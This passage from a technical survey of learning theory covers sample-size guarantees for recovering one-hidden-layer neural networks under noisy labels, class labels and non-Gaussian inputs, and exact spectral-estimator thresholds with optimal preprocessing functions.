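| 32 | 608 | 0% | 100% |

No run started inside the proved basin, yet every run with at least 152 examples succeeded. The theorem asks for about $2\times10^{16}$ examples.

Most of this gap comes from the sample bound, which grows as $k^2d^8$. Cheng uses one sample for both stages, and so needs a curvature bound that holds everywhere. To get this bound, the proof controls the sampling error for all symmetric $d\times d$ matrices, not only those of rank $k$, and uses only the variance of that error. The proved radius is also small, at $\sqrt{0.5}/(4\cdot13)\approx0.014$, where 0.5 is the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $WW^\top$ and 13 is $d+3$. With 608 examples, $\sqrt{d/n}$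 is about 0.13, roughly ten times that radius. If the error of the estimate keeps falling as $1/\sqrt n$, the starting points should enter the proved basin at perhaps $10^5$ examples. This is far fewer than the theorem requires, but hundreds of times more than recovery took.

The predicted convergence rate, by contrast, is accurate. In a separate experiment with $d=8$, $k=2$ and 800 examples, Cheng started gradient flow slightly away from the true weights, in the flattest direction, and measured how fast the error decayed. For five teachers with different smallest eigenvalues, the measured rate matched the smallest curvature, excluding rotations, to within 0.03%.

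## Noisy labels, class labels and inputs that are not Gaussian

The full guarantee of Zhong and colleagues assumes noiseless labels, smooth activations, Gaussian inputs and fresh examples for every gradient step. Between 2015 and 2019, several groups proved the first results without one or more of these conditions. Later work has mostly widened the range of inputs allowed.

### Noisy labels and the ReLU

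If the label noise has mean zero and is independent of the input, its product with any Hermite tensor averages to zero. The noise therefore leaves every moment in the spectral estimate unchanged and only increases the sampling error. For one ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1, the mean squared label is 0.5, so noise with variance 0.5 roughly doubles the number of examples that the subspace step needs.

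Noise affects gradient descent more, because the sampled gradient is no longer zero at the true weights. Its squared length there is proportional to the noise variance times $d/n$. Gradient descent therefore converges near the true weights but not to them, and extra steps do not help.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning One-hidden-layer ReLU Networks via Gradient Descent*, published in 2019, gave the first guarantee of this kind for ReLU teachers with several neurons. Every output weight is 1, and the noise has Gaussian-like tails of scale $\nu$. Suppose the spectral estimate $\hat W_0$ satisfies $\|\hat W_0-W\|_F\le c\,\sigma_k/(\lambda\kappa^3k^2)$ for a small constant $c$, where $\sigma_k$ is the smallest singular value of $W$ and $\lambda$ is the measure of conditioning from the basin theorem. Suppose also that, up to a constant and a logarithm,

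$$n\ge \frac{d\,k^9\lambda^4\kappa^{10}}{\sigma_k^2}\,(\|W\|_F^2+\nu^2).$$

Then, with high probability, $T$ gradient steps of size $\eta$ (at most of order $1/(\kappa k^2)$) give

$$\|\hat W_T-W\|_F^2\le\Big(1-\frac{c'\eta}{\lambda\kappa^2}\Big)^T\|\hat W_0-W\|_F^2+C\,\lambda^2\kappa^4k^5\,\frac{d\log n}{n}\,(\|W\|_F^2+\nu^2).$$

The first term shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The second is the error floor, which depends only on the sample and falls as $d\log n/n$.

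The difficulty with the ReLU is its kink. The gradient of the sampled loss jumps whenever a change in the weights switches a neuron on or off for one of the examples. Averaging over all Gaussian inputs smooths out these jumps, so the proof takes its curvature bound from the loss with unlimited data and treats the finite sample as a disturbance. A lemma bounds the difference between the two gradients everywhere in the basin by a multiple of

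$$k^{5/2}\sqrt{\frac{d\log n}{n}}\,(\|W\|_F+\nu).$$

At each step, the unlimited-data gradient shrinks the error by a fixed factor, while the disturbance adds a bounded amount. These two effects balance at the error floor.

This approach also enlarges the proved basin. Zhang, Yu and colleagues use a calculation by Safran and Shamir in which the ReLU's Hessian changes in proportion to the distance moved, rather than to the square root of that distance as in the earlier proof. The basin's radius, relative to the largest singular value of $W$, now falls as $1/(k^2\kappa^4\lambda)$ instead of $1/(k^2\kappa^5\lambda^2)$.

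Gradient descent can reuse the same examples at every step because the lemma covers every student in the basin at once. The proof uses a fine grid of students covering the basin. The number of grid points is exponential in $dk$, but the probability that the bound fails at a given point is exponentially small in $n$. A sample size linear in $d$ is therefore enough to make it unlikely that the bound fails anywhere on the grid.

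The preprint's argument for students between grid points is incomplete. Moving to the nearest grid point changes a neuron's state only for examples in a thin wedge between two hyperplanes. The proof bounds the probability that an example lands in one such wedge, but it needs a bound that holds for all wedges at once. The gap looks repairable. With a fine enough grid, probably no wedge holds more than about $2d$ examples, and these change the gradient by order $d\log n/n$, which is less than the lemma already allows.

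The floor is unrealistically high. It stays above zero even when $\nu=0$, although the sampled gradient then vanishes at the true weights, because the lemma uses the same bound on the gradient error everywhere in the basin. For $k=5$ and $\kappa=2$, the factor $\lambda^2\kappa^4k^5$ is at least 200,000. Ignoring the constant, a relative error of $10^{-3}$ would require more than $10^{12}$ examples per dimension. In a noiseless simulation with the same $k$ and $\kappa$, 500 examples per dimension were enough for the training loss to fall exponentially.

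The dependence on $d/n$ is more credible. With noise of variance 0.1, Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that the final errors for $d$ equal to 10, 25 and 50 aligned when plotted against $n/d$. Their theorem's error floor implies that the number of examples must grow as $1/\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, to reach a squared error of $\varepsilon$. A remark after the theorem gives this number as proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, but that rate applies only to the number of gradient steps.

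### Class labels

A class label is 0 or 1, so it is a noisy reading of a probability. In the model of Fu and colleagues, the teacher has sigmoid neurons and gives the label 1 with probability

$$p_W(x)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\phi(w_i\cdot x).$$

The learner minimises the cross-entropy loss, which averages $-\log p_{\hat W}(x)$ over the examples labelled 1 and $-\log(1-p_{\hat W}(x))$ over those labelled 0.

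The derivatives of this loss have $p(1-p)$ in the denominator, where $p$ is the student's probability, so they could blow up when the student is nearly certain. The sigmoid prevents this for the gradient. If the label is 1, one example contributes $-\phi'(\hat w_i\cdot x)\,x/(kp)$ to the gradient for neuron $i$. Since $\phi'=\phi(1-\phi)$ and $kp$ is at least $\phi(\hat w_i\cdot x)$, the factor multiplying $x$ has absolute value at most 1. The same bound holds for the label 0.

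The main theorem bounds the sampled Hessian at every student in a ball around the teacher, with radius of order $\rho/(\sqrt k\,\kappa^2\lambda)$. If the weight vectors have length at most 1 and $n$ is at least of order $d\,k^5\log^2 d\,(\kappa^2\lambda/\rho)^2$, then with high probability all eigenvalues of these Hessians lie between order $\rho/(k^2\kappa^2\lambda)$ and a constant. Here $\rho$ is the curvature measure from the basin theorem with its third term dropped.

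This bound holds wherever gradient descent goes in the ball, so the learner does not need fresh examples. The proof again uses a covering grid, and the sigmoid makes the step between grid points easier because its derivatives are continuous.

Controlling the Hessian also gives a more precise conclusion than the ReLU theorem. The sampled loss has exactly one minimum in the ball, and gradient descent converges to it exponentially fast. Because the labels are random, this minimum differs from the true weights, but its distance from them falls as $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$.

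Fu and colleagues prove the same for a non-overlapping convolutional network, which splits the input into $k$ patches of $d/k$ coordinates and applies one shared filter $w$ to each. Written as a fully connected network, it has orthogonal weight vectors of equal length, so $\kappa=\lambda=1$. The curvature measure is also larger, because changes to two neurons' separate weights can partly cancel in the output, whereas a change to a shared filter changes all neurons together. The measure is therefore the smaller of $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[\phi'(z)^2z^2]$, where $z$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\|w\|$.

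| | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown weights | $dk$ | $d/k$ |
| $\rho$ for weight vectors of length 1 | 0.0021 | 0.024 |
| Smallest curvature, up to a constant | $\rho/(k^2\kappa^2\lambda)$ | $\rho/k$ |
| Distance from minimum to truth, divided by $\sqrt{d\log n/n}$ | $k^{9/4}\kappa^2\lambda/\rho$ | $k/\rho$ |

The required sample size is proportional to $1/\rho^2$, so the larger $\rho$ alone reduces it about 120-fold if the unspecified constants are similar. Both bounds contain $d\,k^5$ even though the convolutional network has $k^2$ times fewer unknown weights, so the convolutional bound is probably loose.

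The initialisation uses the usual moment procedure. The average label for a given input is the teacher's output, so class labels have the same Hermite moments as the real-valued output. Since the sigmoid's second Hermite moment is zero, the algorithm finds the signal subspace from the third moment and a random probe vector.

If the output weights are known, the learner can calculate the length of each weight vector from the neuron's first-moment coefficient, which increases with the length, from 0.207 at length 1 to 0.303 at length 2. The proof requires the first non-zero coefficient to be strictly monotone near the true lengths, with a slope bounded away from zero.

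In this model, the first moment would be a fairly safe replacement for the inefficient random probe vector. Because all output weights are positive, the first moment has a nonzero inner product with every neuron's weight vector as long as no two weight vectors are more than 90 degrees apart.

### Known input densities and score functions

Hermite tensors work because the inputs are Gaussian. With other inputs they can give a wrong answer even with unlimited data. Suppose the coordinates are independent with variance 1 and follow the logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the Gaussian. Let the teacher be one squared neuron with weight vector $w=(0.866,0.5)$. For Gaussian inputs the second moment $\mathbb{E}[y(xx^\top-I)]$ would be $2ww^\top$. For logistic inputs it is

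$$2ww^\top+1.2\begin{pmatrix}0.75&0\\0&0.25\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2.4&0.866\\0.866&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

where 1.2 is the amount by which the coordinates' fourth moment exceeds the Gaussian value of 3. The leading eigenvector is 6.4 degrees away from $w$. The other eigenvalue is 0.42 instead of 0, which would suggest a second neuron.

Janzamin and colleagues had already dealt with this problem in 2015, for inputs with a known smooth density $p$. They replace the Hermite tensor of order $m$ with the score function

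$$S_m(x)=(-1)^m\,\frac{\nabla^m p(x)}{p(x)},$$

where $\nabla^m$ collects all partial derivatives of order $m$. Integration by parts shows why this works. In one dimension, if $f(x)$ is the average label at $x$ and $f\,p$ vanishes at the ends of the range, then

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,S_1(x)]=-\int f(x)\,p'(x)\,dx=\int f'(x)\,p(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}[f'(x)].$$

Repeating the step gives $\mathbb{E}[y\,S_m(x)]=\mathbb{E}[\nabla^m f(x)]$. For a one-hidden-layer teacher, the third-order moment is therefore

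$$\mathbb{E}[y\,S_3(x)]=\sum_{i=1}^k v_i\,\mathbb{E}[\phi'''(w_i\cdot x)]\;w_i^{\otimes3},$$

and the learner can decompose it as before. Only the average label at each input matters, so the method covers noise and class labels too.

For a standard Gaussian, $\nabla p=-x\,p$ and $\nabla^2p=(xx^\top-I)\,p$, so the first two score functions are the Hermite tensors $x$ and $xx^\top-I$. For the logistic inputs above, each coordinate of $S_1$ is $1.81\tanh(0.907\,x_a)$, and the corresponding second moment is exactly $2ww^\top$.

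The learner needs to know $p$ only up to a constant factor, because that factor cancels in the ratio. The number of examples needed depends on the typical size of the third-order score tensor, so densities with steep slopes relative to their height need more examples.

The bound for recovering the neurons' biases is much larger than its main terms suggest. This step divides each label by the input density $p(x)$, and its guarantee contains a polynomial in $1/\psi$, where $\psi$ is the smallest density on the ball that contains the inputs. $1/\psi$ is exponential in the dimension $d$. For example, when $d = 100$ and each coordinate has variance 1, a typical input lies at distance about 10 from the origin. A ball of that radius has a volume of about $10^{60}$, so $\psi$ cannot exceed $10^{-60}$. The step that recovers the weight directions does not divide by the density in this way.

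If the density is unknown, the learner must estimate it or its score function. This requires only unlabelled inputs, but Janzamin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard in general. They point to cases where it is feasible, such as Gaussian mixtures, and to experiments in which the learner chooses the inputs and so knows their density. Their sample bound assumes exact score functions. An error in the score function biases the moments, and more labelled examples do not remove that bias. The logistic example shows this bias, because using Hermite tensors there treats the density as Gaussian.

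Later papers studied other input distributions. *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks under General Input Distributions* (2018) builds a training loss from estimated score functions and proves that the landscape of this loss lets a learner recover the teacher for a wide range of smooth input densities. It identifies estimating the score function as the main challenge. *Learning and generalization of one-hidden-layer neural networks, going beyond standard Gaussian data* (2022) returns to class labels and the cross-entropy loss, with inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians.

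### Correlated and rotation-invariant inputs

The theory for standard Gaussian inputs also covers Gaussian inputs with a known covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The learner multiplies each input by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which makes it standard Gaussian, and then recovers the transformed weight vectors $\Sigma^{1/2}w_i$. This can increase $\kappa$ by a factor of up to the square root of the condition number of $\Sigma$.

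For a single neuron, the learner does not need this transformation. Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Spectral Estimators for Structured Generalized Linear Models via Approximate Message Passing*, estimated the true direction with the leading eigenvector of $\sum_j\mathcal T(y_j)\,x_jx_j^\top$, where $\mathcal T$ is a preprocessing function. They calculated the exact overlap between the two for a fixed sampling ratio $n/d$. The $\mathcal T$ that needs the fewest examples depends on $\Sigma$ only through the average variance of the coordinates. That average is easy to estimate, whereas estimating all of $\Sigma$ typically takes more examples than the spectral estimate itself. The theory excludes covariance matrices with isolated large eigenvalues, because these produce leading eigenvectors unrelated to the teacher.

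In *Optimal Estimation in Orthogonally Invariant Generalized Linear Models*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to inputs that also depend on one another. The matrix of all inputs can have any singular values, provided its singular vectors point in random directions. Their spectral estimate achieves weak recovery at the smallest sampling ratio conjectured to be possible for an efficient algorithm. They refine it with approximate message passing instead of gradient descent. The accuracy of this iterative method can be predicted exactly at each step.

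The method was tested on phase retrieval, where the label is the absolute value of $w\cdot x$ plus noise, with input matrices from genomics and imaging. Its predictions stayed accurate although these matrices do not satisfy the assumption. An algorithm optimal for independent Gaussian inputs and gradient descent from a spectral start both did worse than the method. The 2023 and 2026 results both concern one direction, so they do not show how to separate several neurons.

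Another line of work keeps the examples independent and assumes only that the input distribution is unchanged by rotation. Joshi, Koubbi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning single-index models via harmonic decomposition*, split each input into its length and direction, and replace Hermite polynomials with spherical harmonics, the corresponding polynomials on the sphere. For Gaussian inputs, harmonics of degree 1 or 2 always give both the best known sample size and the best known running time. For other rotation-invariant inputs, the degree that needs the fewest examples can differ from the one that needs the least computing time, and probably no algorithm achieves both.

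Their analysis also shows that the lengths of Gaussian inputs are useful, although they contain no information about the teacher's direction. For a neuron whose first informative moment has order 4, even after the best transformation of the labels, algorithms that use the lengths take time of order $d^3$, up to a logarithm. Algorithms that use only the inputs' directions need time of order at least $d^4$, according to a lower bound in a standard restricted model of computation.

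*Statistical-Computational Trade-offs in Learning Multi-Index Models via Harmonic Analysis* (Latourelle-Vigeant and Misiakiewicz, 2026) extends this theory to labels that depend on several directions. Its spectral algorithms recover the signal subspace in stages and nearly match the lower bounds for restricted classes of algorithms, but they do not identify individual weight vectors within the subspace.

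### Images and information in the phases

Natural images are neither Gaussian nor rotation-invariant. Their statistics are roughly the same at every position, so it is natural to describe them by their Fourier coefficients. The amplitudes determine the correlations between pairs of pixels, and the phases carry the higher-order structure, such as edges.

In *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026) studied how quickly a single neuron can learn from phases alone. The problem has no teacher network. One class is Gaussian noise, and the other is the same noise with the phase changed at one frequency, a change designed to preserve the mean and all pairwise correlations. The neuron has to find the two directions in input space that correspond to that frequency.

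The label-weighted second moment is zero in this problem because both classes have the same covariance. The classes first differ at order 4. Ricci and colleagues prove that, for isotropic inputs (those with identity covariance), online gradient descent, which uses each example once, finds neither direction if $n$ is much smaller than $d^3$. It weakly recovers both if $n$ is much larger than $d^3\log^2d$. For patches of $16\times16$ pixels, $d^3$ is about 17 million.

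The lower bound applies to online gradient descent, but not to every method. In the one-neuron setting of Joshi and colleagues, online gradient descent also needs order $d^3$ examples to use harmonics of degree 4, but a spectral method that flattens the fourth-order tensor into a matrix needs only order $d^2$. A similar reduction in examples may be possible for phases.

Real images are easier to learn from than this theorem suggests, and their Fourier amplitudes seem to be part of the reason. The variance of an image's Fourier coefficients falls as a power of the frequency, so a few low frequencies dominate. If the changed frequency has variance $\lambda_0$ and the neuron has overlap $\alpha$ with the relevant directions, the signal in the expected loss is about $\lambda_0^2\alpha^4$. At a random start $\alpha^2$ is about $1/d$, so the signal is about $1/d^2$ for isotropic inputs. If $\lambda_0$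 grows as $\sqrt d$, the signal rises to about $1/d$, the same size as in a problem whose signal appears at order 2.

Ricci and colleagues therefore conjecture that a power-law spectrum reduces the number of examples needed from about $d^3$ to about $d$, up to logarithmic factors. They have not proved this, because they did not calculate the random fluctuations of gradient descent for these inputs, and they approximated the power law with a fixed number of large variances. Their experiments support a speed-up. On textures, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, networks began learning later when all amplitudes were equal. Giving both classes the same natural amplitudes made learning faster again, even though the amplitudes could not help distinguish the classes.

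## The number of examples per dimension at which a spectral estimate starts to work

The guarantees so far show that the number of examples grows in proportion to $d$, but their constants are too large to be useful in practice, reaching $10^{12}$ examples per dimension in one case. Theory gives an exact constant for the narrower question of when the spectral estimate first achieves weak recovery. This constant is a threshold on the sampling ratio $\alpha=n/d$, which is held fixed as $n$ and $d$ grow together, and it takes values such as 1/2 and 1.

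When $\alpha=n/d$ is fixed, the sampling error stays the same size as $n$ and $d$ grow, because it depends on $\sqrt{d/n}=1/\sqrt\alpha$. We therefore cannot treat the data matrix as its average plus a small disturbance.

### The bulk and the outlier

Take one neuron with direction $\bar w$, so that the label depends on the input only through $z=\bar w\cdot x$, possibly with noise. The learner computes the leading eigenvector of

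$$D=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathcal T(y_j)\,x_jx_j^\top,$$

where the preprocessing function $\mathcal T$ turns each label into a weight. With $\mathcal T(y)=y$, this matrix has the same eigenvectors as the sampled second Hermite moment.

The average of $D$ has eigenvalue $b=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal T(y)z^2]$ along $\bar w$ and $a=\mathbb{E}[\mathcal T(y)]$ in every other direction. If $b>a$, unlimited data would give $\bar w$ exactly. But at a fixed sampling ratio, the noise eigenvalues spread over an interval called the bulk instead of converging to $a$. For example, if every weight is 1, the bulk at four examples per dimension runs from 0.25 to 2.25, even though every eigenvalue of the average matrix is 1.

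Lu and Li (2017), in *Phase Transitions of Spectral Initialization for High-Dimensional Nonconvex Estimation*, calculated when an eigenvalue escapes from the bulk and what its eigenvector then reveals. Their formulas are simplest when every weight is 0 or 1:

$$\text{bulk edge}=\Big(\sqrt a+\frac1{\sqrt\alpha}\Big)^2,\qquad \text{outlier}=b+\frac{b}{\alpha(b-a)},\qquad \text{overlap}^2=\frac{\alpha-\alpha_c}{\alpha+1/(b-a)}.$$

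The outlier exists only above the critical ratio $\alpha_c=a/(b-a)^2$. Below it, the leading eigenvalue stays at the bulk edge and the overlap tends to zero.

Suppose the neuron squares its input, so $y=z^2$, and the learner keeps only examples with labels above 1.5. This keeps 22% of the data and gives $a=0.221$, $b=0.682$ and a critical ratio of 1.04. At $\alpha=4$ the bulk extends to 0.94, above the average signal eigenvalue of 0.68. Sampling also raises the signal eigenvalue, to 1.05, so it remains above the bulk, and its eigenvector has overlap 0.69 with the truth. At $\alpha=1$ the bulk extends to 2.16 and no eigenvalue separates from it.

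The Davis–Kahan theorem gives no information for this rule until $\alpha$ is at least about 25. At $\alpha=4$, the error matrix has norm at least $0.94-0.22=0.72$ and the gap is $b-a=0.46$, so the theorem bounds the sine of the angle by a number above 3.

Lu and Li checked their predictions in simulations with $d=4096$, averaging over 16 runs, and found close agreement. They also point out that the power method works well above the critical ratio, because the leading eigenvalue keeps a fixed distance from the next one. Below the critical ratio, the gap closes as $d$ grows, and the power method converges more and more slowly to a vector that contains no information.

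### Why an outlier means positive overlap

Choose coordinates in which $\bar w$ is the first axis, and write $x'$ for the other $d-1$ coordinates of the input. The matrix then has the block form

$$D=\begin{pmatrix}\hat b&q^\top\\ q&P\end{pmatrix},\qquad q=\frac1n\sum_j\mathcal T(y_j)z_jx'_j,\qquad P=\frac1n\sum_j\mathcal T(y_j)x'_jx_j'^\top,$$

where $\hat b$ is the sample version of $b$. The labels do not depend on $x'$, so $P$ contains only noise, and its largest eigenvalue is the bulk edge.

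Let $(\beta,r)$ be a unit eigenvector of $D$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$. Its first coordinate $\beta$ is the overlap. The lower rows of the eigenvalue equation give $\beta q+Pr=\lambda r$, so

$$r=\beta\,(\lambda I-P)^{-1}q.$$

If $\lambda$ exceeds the bulk edge by $\gamma$, the inverse matrix has norm at most $1/\gamma$, and therefore $\|r\|\le|\beta|\,\|q\|/\gamma$. An eigenvector with $\beta$ near zero would have $r$ near zero as well, which is impossible for a vector of length 1. Combining this with $\beta^2+\|r\|^2=1$ gives

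$$\beta^2\ge\frac{1}{1+\|q\|^2/\gamma^2}.$$

In the example at $\alpha=4$, $\|q\|^2$ is about 0.17 and $\gamma$ is 0.11, which guarantees an overlap of at least 0.26. The exact overlap is much higher, at 0.69, but the crude bound is enough to show why separation from the bulk implies weak recovery.

### The best preprocessing function

The number of examples needed depends strongly on the choice of $\mathcal T$. Lu and Li recount that the earliest analysis for squared neurons used $\mathcal T(y)=y$ and needed order $d\log^3d$ examples. Later work reduced this to $d\log d$, and then to order $d$ by discarding the largest labels, since a single large label can create its own outlier, as in the earlier squared-ReLU example.

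For general weights, Lu and Li's result takes a compact form in terms of two functions of the label:

$$C(y)=\mathbb{E}[z^2\mid y],\qquad f_\lambda(y)=\frac{\mathcal T(y)}{\lambda-\mathcal T(y)},$$

where $\lambda$ is above the largest weight. The limiting overlap satisfies

$$\frac1\alpha=\mathbb{E}[f_\lambda\,(C-1)],\qquad \text{overlap}^2=\frac{1/\alpha-\mathbb{E}[f_\lambda^2]}{1/\alpha-\mathbb{E}[f_\lambda^2]+\mathbb{E}[f_\lambda^2\,C]}.$$

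The first equation fixes $\lambda$. If no solution makes the numerator positive, the overlap is zero. The numerator vanishes at a critical ratio, so there both $\mathbb{E}[f_\lambda^2]$ and $\mathbb{E}[f_\lambda(C-1)]$ equal $1/\alpha_c$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\frac1{\alpha_c^2}=\mathbb{E}[f_\lambda(C-1)]^2\le\mathbb{E}[f_\lambda^2]\,\mathbb{E}[(C-1)^2]=\frac1{\alpha_c}\,\mathbb{E}[(C-1)^2],$$

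and therefore $1/\alpha_c\le\mathbb{E}[(C(y)-1)^2]$. Equality requires $f_\lambda=C-1$, which means that $\mathcal T(y)$ is proportional to $1-1/C(y)$.

Lu and Li assumed non-negative weights, but this optimal function is negative whenever $C(y)<1$. Mondelli and Montanari (2017), in *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval*, extended the theory to weights of either sign and proved that the bound is attainable. For a given $\alpha>\alpha_c$, their preprocessing function is

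$$\mathcal T_\alpha(y)=\frac{C(y)-1}{C(y)-1+\sqrt{\alpha/\alpha_c}},$$

which approaches $1-1/C(y)$ as $\alpha$ falls to $\alpha_c$.

For a squared neuron, $C(y)=y$, so near the threshold a label of 10 gets weight 0.9 and a label of 0.1 gets weight −9. The small labels matter because they come from inputs nearly orthogonal to $\bar w$, and a negative weight lowers the eigenvalues along those inputs. Earlier rules detected only directions in which labels are large. Mondelli and Montanari show that any non-negative preprocessing function has a strictly higher threshold than the optimal function. For example, the best rule that keeps only labels above a cut-off uses a cut-off of about 2.7 and has a critical ratio of 0.87, compared with 0.5 for the optimal function.

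They also tried the function on a photograph of a painting, using simulated diffraction patterns instead of Gaussian inputs. The function gave a good estimate of the image at $\alpha=4$. An older rule that discards large labels needed $\alpha=12$ for a similar result.

Preprocessing can also make the spectral estimate work for activations whose second Hermite moment is zero. For a tanh neuron, $\mathcal T(y)=y^2$ gives $b>a$. No preprocessing function helps if the label is only the sign of $z$, because then $C(y)=1$ for both labels. The first moment still reveals the direction in that case, and a later section covers activations for which the first moment fails too.

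With a badly chosen $\mathcal T$, more data can make the estimate worse. Lu and Li constructed an example in which the estimate alternates between informative and uninformative as $\alpha$ grows, before becoming permanently informative.

### Several neurons, and where scalar weights fall short

With $k$ neurons, let $z$ be the vector of the input's $k$ coordinates in an orthonormal basis of the signal subspace. The conditional second moment $C(y)=\mathbb{E}[zz^\top\mid y]$ is now a $k\times k$ matrix whose average over labels is the identity. The difference $C(y)-I$ measures how knowing the label changes the second moments of $z$. The theory assumes that $k$ stays fixed as $d$ grows.

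Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli (2025), in *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models*, analysed the same matrix $D$, with one number as the weight of each example. Up to $k$ eigenvalues can leave the bulk, possibly at different sampling ratios, and the eigenvectors of those that do overlap with the signal subspace. The lowest critical ratio for any scalar preprocessing function satisfies

$$\frac1{\alpha_{\text{scalar}}}=\max_{\|u\|=1}\mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top(C(y)-I)u)^2\big].$$

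This is the one-neuron formula applied to the direction $u$ in the signal subspace that is easiest to detect. The corresponding weight at the threshold is $1-1/(u^\top C(y)u)$.

One test of the theory used $d=1500$ and labels that equal $|w_1\cdot x|$ with probability 0.6 and $|w_2\cdot x|$ otherwise, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ have inner product 0.3. With the function that is optimal for a single direction, the second eigenvector overlapped with either weight vector only for $\alpha$ above 19, whereas the threshold was below 7 with the function designed for the mixture.

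Scalar weights can lose information when different labels point to different directions. A simple example, though not a neural network, is the label $y=z_1/z_2$, which determines the line through the origin on which $(z_1,z_2)$ lies but not the distance from the origin. If $e$ is a unit vector along that line, then $C(y)=2ee^\top$. For a unit vector $u$ at angle $\theta$ to $e$, $u^\top(C(y)-I)u=\cos2\theta$. All lines are equally likely, so the square of this value averages 1/2, and the best threshold with scalar weights is 2 examples per dimension.

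A learner could do better by testing two candidate directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ together. If both are right, the point $(v_1\cdot x,\,v_2\cdot x)$ lies on the line given by the label. A $2\times2$ matrix weight can express this joint condition by rewarding points along the line and penalising points away from it, whereas a scalar weight can only reward or penalise the length of a projection.

### Matrix weights from approximate message passing

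Defilippis and colleagues obtained suitable matrix weights from approximate message passing, an iterative algorithm that keeps a $d\times k$ estimate $\hat W$ of the hidden directions and, for each example, a vector $\omega_j$ that tracks that example's projected input. Each round updates one from the other and subtracts a correction for the influence that an example had on its own estimate in the previous round. The correction makes the errors behave like fresh Gaussian noise, so a recursion on $k\times k$ matrices, called state evolution, predicts the overlap after every round. The algorithm is provably optimal among first-order methods, which include gradient descent.

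If $\mathbb{E}[z\mid y]=0$ for every label, the algorithm makes no progress from $\hat W=0$. A small departure from zero evolves, to first order, as

$$\omega_j\leftarrow\hat W^\top x_j-(C(y_j)-I)\,\omega_j^{\text{old}},\qquad \hat W\leftarrow\frac1d\sum_jx_j\big((C(y_j)-I)\,\omega_j\big)^\top.$$

State evolution then gives the effect of one round on the matrix $M$ of overlaps between the estimate and the truth:

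$$M\leftarrow\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C(y)-I)\,M\,(C(y)-I)\big].$$

A small overlap grows if $\alpha$ is large enough for this map to stretch some matrix $M$. For the ratio label, $C(y)-I$ is a reflection, so its square is the identity. If $M$ is a multiple of the identity, each round then multiplies it by $\alpha$, and the overlap grows once $\alpha$ exceeds 1, which is half the best scalar threshold.

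Troiani and colleagues calculated this threshold in 2024, but their algorithm had to start with a little information about the true directions. Defilippis and colleagues removed this requirement by noting that repeating a linear update amounts to running the power method, so the learner can instead compute the leading eigenvector of the corresponding matrix.

The form of the weights follows from the two updates. When $\omega_j$ stops changing, the first becomes $C(y_j)\,\omega_j=\hat W^\top x_j$. Solving for $\omega_j$ and substituting into the second gives

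$$\hat W=\frac1d\sum_jx_jx_j^\top\,\hat W\,\big(I-C(y_j)^{-1}\big).$$

Each example therefore has the matrix weight $\mathcal T(y)=I-C(y)^{-1}$, which reduces to Mondelli and Montanari's $1-1/C(y)$ for one neuron. The data matrix becomes

$$D=\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\mathcal T(y_j)\otimes x_jx_j^\top,$$

a $k\times k$ arrangement of $d\times d$ blocks in which each entry of $\mathcal T(y_j)$ weights one block. The learner reshapes its leading eigenvector, which has $kd$ entries, into a $d\times k$ estimate.

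Defilippis and colleagues conjectured that an eigenvalue of this matrix leaves the bulk exactly at the message-passing threshold, and that its eigenvector then achieves weak recovery. Their simulations, with dimensions up to 10,000, supported this. When all the matrices $C(y)$ share eigenvectors, the problem splits into $k$ problems with scalar weights, which existing theory covers. Examples are the average of $k$ squared neurons, with threshold $k/2$, and the product $z_1z_2$, with threshold 0.59. Matrix weights do not lower the threshold in such cases, so they have an advantage only for teachers whose matrices $C(y)$ have different eigenvectors.

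### The exact threshold

The general case was harder because the weights no longer commute and every block reuses the same inputs. In August 2026, Krzakala, Mergny and Piccolo (2026), in *Spectral Phase Transitions in Gaussian Multi-Index Models*, proved the conjecture for the symmetric matrix above. Their theorem gives the critical ratio as

$$\frac1{\alpha_c}=\Big\|\mathbb{E}\big[(C(y)-I)\otimes(C(y)-I)\big]\Big\|_{\text{op}}.$$

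The operator norm is the largest factor by which the map $M\mapsto\mathbb{E}[(C(y)-I)M(C(y)-I)]$ can stretch a matrix, so the threshold matches that of message passing. Restricting $M$ to the form $uu^\top$ and keeping only the component of the result along $uu^\top$ gives the scalar formula of Kovačević and colleagues.

The proof follows the same outline as for one neuron. It first locates the bulk and shows that noise alone cannot produce eigenvalues beyond the bulk's upper edge. A small deterministic equation then determines whether the signal creates an outlier, and a block argument like the earlier one shows that an outlier's eigenvector overlaps with the signal subspace. Krzakala and colleagues also proved that no other bounded matrix weights of any fixed size have a lower threshold. With the optimal weights, the informative and uninformative ranges of $\alpha$ cannot alternate.

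The weights $I-C(y)^{-1}$ are optimal in this full form when the strongest signal fills the whole signal subspace. Otherwise, the learner restricts $C(y)$ to the part of the subspace that contains the strongest signal and applies the formula there. Take the mixture of $|w_1\cdot x|$ and $|w_2\cdot x|$ again, but with orthogonal vectors of length 1. Then

$$C(y)-I=(y^2-1)\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0\\0&0.4\end{pmatrix}.$$

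Since $\mathbb{E}[(y^2-1)^2]=2$, the first direction alone has a threshold of $1/(2\cdot0.36)=1.39$, and the second has a threshold of $1/(2\cdot0.16)=3.1$. The optimal method uses the scalar weight $1-1/(0.4+0.6y^2)$ and does not recover the second direction.

As this example shows, a method can pass the theorem's threshold and still miss most of the neurons. Weak recovery here requires only that a non-vanishing part of the estimate lies in the signal subspace, whereas the definition in the first section requires overlap with every direction in that subspace.

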